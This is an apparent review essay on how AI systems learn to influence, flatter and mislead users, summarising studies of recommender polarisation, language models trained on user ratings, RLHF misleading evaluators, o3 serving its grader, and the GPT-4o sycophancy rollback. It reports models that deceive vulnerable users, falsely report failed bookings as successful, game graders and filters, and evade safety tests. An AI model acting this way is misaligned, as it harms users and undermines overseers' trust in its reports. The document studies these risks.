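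Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated audience to change, so the simulation is not evidence about how real readers respond to news. It does show that a new training method can increase a system's influence on people even if developers keep the same measure of success. Their remedy was to rotate programs among separate environments so that none benefits from its earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

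### From an incentive to a harmful system

As with manipulation, a system may have an incentive to change a person without learning to do so. The definition concerns the best possible policies, and real systems often fall short of them. They may have too little data or capacity, or find an easier way to earn reward. In the news simulation, the outer layer increased the shift only among fairly accurate recommenders, which suggests that weak systems may miss opportunities that stronger ones find. But *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes language models that did learn to manipulate some users after training on thumbs-up ratings.

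Critics can also object that Bob's case depends on the numbers. If converted Bob scored conspiracy material at +20, converting him would raise the total score only at horizons above 12 steps, and at +10 or less it would never do so. Carroll and colleagues chose scores they thought a reward-learning method might plausibly infer from Bob at each time. Such a method would also pick up moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, so his reward function can change in their model even if his deepest values do not. Their examples show that each objective can fail, and the theorem shows that long horizons can cause problems for many different scores, but neither shows how often this happens with real people.

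A defender of real-time reward might say that if the scores are correct, converting Bob is right. This assumes that one can add up scores over time, and that a point means the same to original Bob as to converted Bob. Original Bob could try to prevent his conversion by scoring it at −10,000, but converted Bob could score it at +10,000, and nothing in the model would show which of them was exaggerating.

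Carroll and colleagues give a stranger example, in which a woman scores a system's actions. At first, she gives doing nothing a 5 and influencing her a 0. Once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward is therefore higher when the system influences her, even though she would rather it did nothing, both before and after she is influenced. The researchers think the system should respect her judgement. Someone who believes that welfare is happiness, and that her scores measure it, might disagree.

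The hardest objection to answer is that the same mathematics also describes changes people welcome, so an influence incentive is not a fault in itself. *Constructive Alignment* points out that many institutions deliberately shape preferences. For example, schools teach children to value fairness and tolerance, and public health programmes try to reduce people's wish to smoke.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and so are the possible actions and their effects. Any objective that uses only this information must therefore treat the two alike, so it cannot get Diana to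 exercise without also converting Bob.

A richer model could include what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the system used false claims or honest encouragement. It could also let people score the change itself. In the present version, Bob can score what the system does, but he cannot directly score becoming a different sort of person. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put every relevant detail into such a model. Even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reason to want an evening on the couch.

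## What models learn when trained on human approval

Much of the evidence about whether AI systems learn to change people comes from simulations, because it would be unethical to let an algorithm practise manipulating the public.

### Simulated audiences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions, measured in degrees like compass bearings. Every user started near 130 degrees and picked items from a feed by a version of the noisy-rationality rule. Users' tastes then moved towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy better, though attachment to their current tastes held them back. The researchers made users choose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so those users more reliably picked items that suited them and a recommender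 could get more engagement from them.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction drove users' tastes to a single spot. A myopic recommender, trained to maximise only the engagement from its next choice, did the same, but less strongly. Users who saw random items kept more varied tastes, which drifted in the opposite direction.

The reinforcement learner earned a total engagement score of 7.49 when judged by users' tastes at the time, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. When judged by users' original tastes, the scores were −0.08 and 1.99. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the reinforcement learner scored well only by the tastes it had changed. The researchers then also rewarded it for suiting users' original tastes and the tastes users would have developed if shown random items. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but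 its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news recommender. It showed each user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five simulated users with different chances of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for either of the others. Some studies of social media suggest that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan, so in the simulation, seeing the other side's posts raised a user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts, up to 75%.

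With left-wing users, the recommender first showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them, and showed left-wing posts for the second half of the session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%. She would then click on about 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 of her 30 posts, compared with 12 if she saw only left-wing posts from the start. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, whose clicks it could not raise this way. It did use it on kinds of partisan users that were absent from its training.

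A much cruder policy earned about as much reward. It recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever source had done best, so it polarised people only by accident. Deliberately polarising people therefore added little reward, yet the algorithm learned to do it every time the researchers retrained the recommender.

In both simulations, the researchers decided how people would change, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple algorithm that provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep learning methods suited to large platforms have no such guarantee. The simulations show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a way to influence people without being shown one, but not that real readers respond in these ways, or strongly enough for a platform's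 algorithm to detect the effect in noisy data.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

A language model can influence people in many more ways than a list of posts can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies have good reasons to train models this way, since users give ratings for free and the model can adapt to individual users.

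The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual replies marked good or bad, made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four settings.

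| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user trying the risky thing and enjoying it | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
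| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The model had behaved well in most of these settings before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Nobody had written a reward for lying, but in the booking setting, for instance, users could not see that the tool had failed, so they were pleased when the model told them they had a ticket.

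At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, because users cannot see a hidden error, but many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

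Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 of them. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, and training rewards even that small gain.

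The model distinguished users by cues in their messages and backgrounds. The result held even when the descriptions left out the word "gullible", which might have made the distinction too easy. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with a particular phrase. In this case, a type of user triggered the behaviour, and no attacker had trained it into the model.

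### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to the training data, using examples of good and bad answers from two public collections. This helped little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that judged conversations against a written set of principles and another that rated harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller would eventually discover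 a false booking, but she might never realise that the assistant had talked her out of a trip to avoid admitting an error.

The filter removed a large share of the conversations, so the model learned from the borderline ones that remained. In the therapy and political settings, those were enough to teach it behaviour that the same filter would flag as harmful. In the other two settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm. Both problems resemble the one that arises when a system searches for plans that a judge will approve, because training kept whatever earned good ratings and passed the filter.

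Standard tests did not reliably detect the change. Training often had no effect on the model's scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users had rewarded it, the scores were the same as before training. The tests use general questions, which are unlikely to contain the cues that set off the targeted behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores, but most of the harm in the therapy setting remained, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

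The researchers also asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving users for their own good. Berlin feared this kind of justification from social reformers. The training had not used written reasoning, so it had affected the model's justifications only indirectly. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence of intent. But a developer checking the reasoning for malice would mostly have found kind intentions.

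All the users in these experiments were simulated, and their ratings followed the researchers' instructions, so the results don't show what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The models were also small, from 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 27 billion for the largest version of Google's Gemma 2, which showed the same pattern. A stronger model might retain its safety training better, but it might also be better at spotting vulnerable people. In exploratory runs, the researchers optimised over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm because the training became unstable, so the results provide little evidence about manipulation that takes weeks.

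### Real people as judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

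For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. They did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

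| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. Careless evaluation doesn't seem to explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

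The evaluators' comments suggest how the model misled them. Before training, it often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself halfway through. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one written after training passed 26.8%, but only the later program passed every test the evaluator thought of.

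When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaw was therefore in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and gave evaluators strict time limits. Evaluators with several hours would have caught more errors, but people who rate chatbots online often spend about a minute doing so.

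These results do not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Training that favours answers which pass a quick check will produce such answers whether or not the model represents the person checking. Wen and colleagues also tried a classifier based on a model's internal state. Similar classifiers had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

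### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, adjusts its behaviour to match when researchers change its beliefs about what will score well. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined versions of o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The grader in this study is an automatic program that scores the model's work, not a person.

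The grader and the user normally prefer the same behaviour, so good behaviour doesn't reveal which of them a model is serving. The researchers separated the two by using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style and users preferred the other. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style that the grader prefers in its training documents, the model is serving the grader rather than the user. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

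On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they read. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

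The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
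| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed honesty would score well, and far less honest when it believed honesty would score badly. A developer whose grader checked for broken promises would have seen excellent behaviour.

The figures come from unfinished versions of o3 working mostly on code, so they don't describe the model OpenAI released. But they suggest a risk in training on users' ratings. The user is then the grader, and a model that has learned to aim at ratings would meet her needs only as far as her ratings reflected them.

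### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings, so their contribution is likely but unproven.

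OpenAI's automated tests before release looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

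A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That weighting should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not a change like Alice's, which left her satisfied in the long term too.

OpenAI's update is the closest real counterpart to the simulated experiments. OpenAI included users' approval in the reward, the model became more agreeable, and the approval figures looked good. The difference is that OpenAI describes a broad change in the model's manner, which people could notice, and reports no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

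### Why Meta kept ratings out of the main reward

Meta met similar problems with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, which Meta developed to increase engagement. The researchers trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions largely agreed with their main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Even so, the researchers concluded that user signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

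Researchers found several ways a model could exploit user feedback. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the ratings favoured flattery. Users seldom rated clarifying questions but did rate final answers, so the ratings also favoured long answers over questions that might have revealed what the person needed. Positive ratings were more common in some types of conversation than in others, so a model trained to predict ratings could do well by recognising the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the reply.

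Meta still used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats to help rank candidate replies for the training data. This is weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, but users' approval influenced what the model learned.

Meta optimised the twelfth version too hard. On users' conversations, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the new version won only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried it on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Its emoji use had also jumped. The team then adjusted its data and capped such win rates at 65%, and engagement rose again in later versions.

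Nie and colleagues see this as evidence that careful monitoring corrects mistakes. It did correct this one, but Meta noticed the failure because the model had become worse at increasing engagement, which the company was trying to maximise. A version that held people's attention by making them more dependent would have raised engagement and passed the same test. The team judged its models on engagement, safety and how well they followed their characters' instructions, none of which measures whether users were better off.

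### How far developers can correct the problem

Developers have reason to deal with sycophancy because it embarrasses them and makes their products less useful, and they can measure and reduce it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, says that sycophancy had "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising became slightly more common, which suggests that training against flattery can push a model too far the other way.

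The same report notes that Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test. Its sycophancy scores may still be accurate. But the late version of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it believed the grader wanted, so a good score is weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being scored.

OpenAI's quick reversal and Meta's refusal to optimise directly for ratings count against the idea that commercial training must end in manipulation. But companies chose to describe these cases, and in both the problem affected ordinary conversations, where it is easier to find than harm to a small group. Suppose that 2% of users are exploitable and that a model gives them harmful encouragement in one conversation out of ten. Only 0.2% of all conversations are then harmful, and a reviewer who reads 200 at random has a 67% chance of finding no harmful ones.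 Yet 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update would have been 10 million people. A trial that compares average ratings would not reveal the harm either, because the targeted users give good ratings.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers inspect suspicious replies from the training conversations, which are sure to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. This works best when the harm is obvious, as in the therapy chats, and less well for a subtle suggestion to cancel a trip. Outsiders cannot make this check, because only the company that trained the model has those conversations.

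## What AI systems do to the people who use them

Anthropic has searched people's conversations with its Claude models for signs of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of these conversations, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic had not told Claude to manipulate these users, so the results describe how a commercial model behaves in ordinary use.

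### Signs of distortion in Claude conversations

The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

- **Reality distortion:** the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral questions to Claude, for example by asking whether she is a good person and accepting the verdict.
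- **Action distortion:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for her.

Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the figures are rough.

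Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

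In the reality distortion cases, Claude mostly agreed too readily with users and seldom invented falsehoods itself. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it. In other conversations, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages for users, with instructions on when to send them. This looks more like sycophancy than a plan to steer anyone, though transcripts are not enough to determine a model's aims.

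An AI system can have the potential to distort a person's beliefs or actions without harming them. Doctors also have great power over what their patients believe and do, and most patients are better off for it. Suppose Dana asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship and sends it unchanged. If the message expresses what she feels, Claude has saved her some effort, but if it doesn't, she has acted against her own values. The transcript may look the same in both cases, because transcripts rarely show what a user's values are.

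Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. Some users, most of whom kept believing the theories, adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but these would be especially hard to see in a single conversation.

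### What users approved of

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, the share was well below average, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Users thus seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings only when they recognise the harm.

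Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply, so their ratings do not show that they prefer distortion to good advice.

Developers usually train on a reward model's scores rather than raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples. The share of distorting replies stayed about the same as the samples grew, whereas it should have fallen if the reward model discouraged distortion. The reward model did not show the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it did not reduce distortion either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the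 replies was sometimes inconsistent.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in conversations that users rated, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued gradually for months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

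Better models could raise the rate of troubling conversations among rated ones without causing more distortion. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations about relationships include 80 troubling ones and 300 complaints about useless answers. If a better model prevents 200 of the complaints, and those users leave no rating, the 80 troubling conversations make up 10% of the total instead of 8%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was right.

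### Models with a hidden goal

Experiments can show whether a conversation changed someone's mind, which is hard to tell from transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again.

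The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of learning more. Some turned over cards that mostly favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. The rest talked to a version with hidden instructions to use manipulative tactics as well, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Participants could then act on the view they had ended up with, for example by signing a petition or by giving up some of their bonus pay to support a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or try their chosen supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants thought real money was at stake.

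| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested bonus pay | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated bonus pay | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

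The rows about switching cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model. The largest effects were in finance. The odds of switching funds (the number who switched divided by the number who didn't) were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards, and 3.05 times as high with the version that only had a goal. Effects on what people did with their money were smaller. Compared with the cards, the odds of investing the bonus were 1.52 and 1.38 times as high, respectively, and the differences in donations and supplement purchases could easily be due to chance.

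These figures measure all persuasion, including persuasion by facts and good arguments. The comparison also depends on how convincing the cards were. The supplement cards took the form of user reviews and changed more minds than the cards about funds or policies did.

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics to measure harm in how a model influences people, separately from harm in the outcome. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, compared with 8.8% for the version that was only given a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an opposing group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may,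 for instance, have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain because another language model identified the tactics. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

In the version that produced the 8.8%, Gemini still had instructions to win people over covertly, so the figure is not the rate at which it manipulates people unprompted. The closest thing to an unprompted rate comes from conversations with simulated users, where 1.9% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions were to help the user reach a decision. That rose to 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when its instructions also called for manipulation. In these conversations, most of the manipulation came from the goal and instructions the researchers supplied.

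Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave a model a more harmful goal. Their 233 participants imagined three situations, either buying things such as a fitness tracker or handling emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful options included buying a probable scam or a cheap product with an expensive subscription, and blaming oneself for everything after a quarrel. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

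One version of GPT-4o had instructions to help. Another had instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful version | Harmful goal | Harmful goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
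| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the one with a harmful goal, but the gap is large either way. The list of strategies made little difference, perhaps because GPT-4o could already use many of them without it. Most participants also found the harmful versions helpful. For purchases, 87% said the version without the list was helpful, and only 13% mentioned any sign of a hidden motive, though the researchers did not ask about one directly.

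Participants in this trial had no money or friendships at stake, and people may guard their own savings more carefully than an imaginary shopper's. They also didn't know any of the products, so they had little to rely on except short descriptions and the assistant's advice. The trial shows that a model can steer people effectively when told to, but it is weak evidence about how often a model would try without such instructions.

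### Whether knowing a person makes influence stronger

Sabour and colleagues gave every version of GPT-4o the participants' personality scores, so their trial cannot show whether the scores made manipulation more effective. Other researchers have compared tailored messages with generic ones, with conflicting results.

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found the tailored messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss political issues with people and tailor the arguments to their demographic details or initial attitudes. All three tailoring methods they tried, including training a model for the purpose, had only small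 effects. The number of facts in the model's replies mattered much more.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. A phone slogan can appeal to an extrovert's love of parties while saying little about the phone, but someone discussing tax policy may care more about the evidence. A generic argument full of relevant facts is also harder to improve on than a generic advertisement. In a conversation, even a model that starts out knowing nothing about a person can respond to her objections as she raises them.

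Later studies disagree on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 has beaten human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but that other large studies found such targeting added little to a strong generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, so there was little evidence until recently.

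Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-matched message raises €2 more than a generic one and a mismatched message raises €4 less. Tailoring then raises more overall only if the model is right about more than two thirds of people. Language models' guesses about individuals are often less reliable than that, which may be one reason tailoring has had uneven effects.

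There is little evidence that a model needs a detailed profile of someone to influence them. The largest changes of mind in DeepMind's experiments came from a model that started with no profile of its users. But these studies mostly tested brief contact and fairly crude profiles, so we can infer little from them about an assistant that has gathered information about someone for years.

### Days and weeks of use

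Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate with every version. Personalisation did not make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. At the end of the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the generic one. But the version with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. The rate at which participants revealed personal information grew faster with the memory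 version, although they did not report being more open with it.

By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those who used the generic version or the one with memory had also become less comfortable asking other people. Those who used the questionnaire version had not, at least with friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people's answers would have changed over the five days without one.

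In a month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold versions of a model and varied whether it remembered earlier chats. Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their attachment and none on their mental health. Even when the model remembered nothing, people with warmer versions rated it as more personalised, by 13 points out of 100, apparently because its warmth gave them the impression that it knew them.

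The researchers set the warmth by altering the model's internal state, so the experiment shows the effects of a given level of warmth regardless of its cause. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects on attachment and on people's wish for AI companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also tested 100 ordinary models released between 2023 and 2025. These models had not been instructed to befriend users, though their developers may have trained them to. Relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the experiment's own scale, which ran from −1 to 1, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 at which the effects peaked.

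About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. Warm versions of the AI produced one more such case for every 23 people than cold versions. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects rather than politics, the difference was one more for every 11. The classification is based on trends in people's ratings over one month and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

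After a month, people who had talked to the model about emotional problems were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, the political group had improved a little and the emotional group had not changed. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random.

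### Advice that always agrees

Training on approval tends to make models agreeable, and several experiments have tested what agreeable advice does to people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic model, they also trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects.

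In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, one group discussed a personal matter with a model that affirmed their views, a second with one that stayed neutral and a third with one that challenged them. A fourth group used no AI. The researchers set each style through instructions, so the results show the effects of sycophancy and not how common it is.

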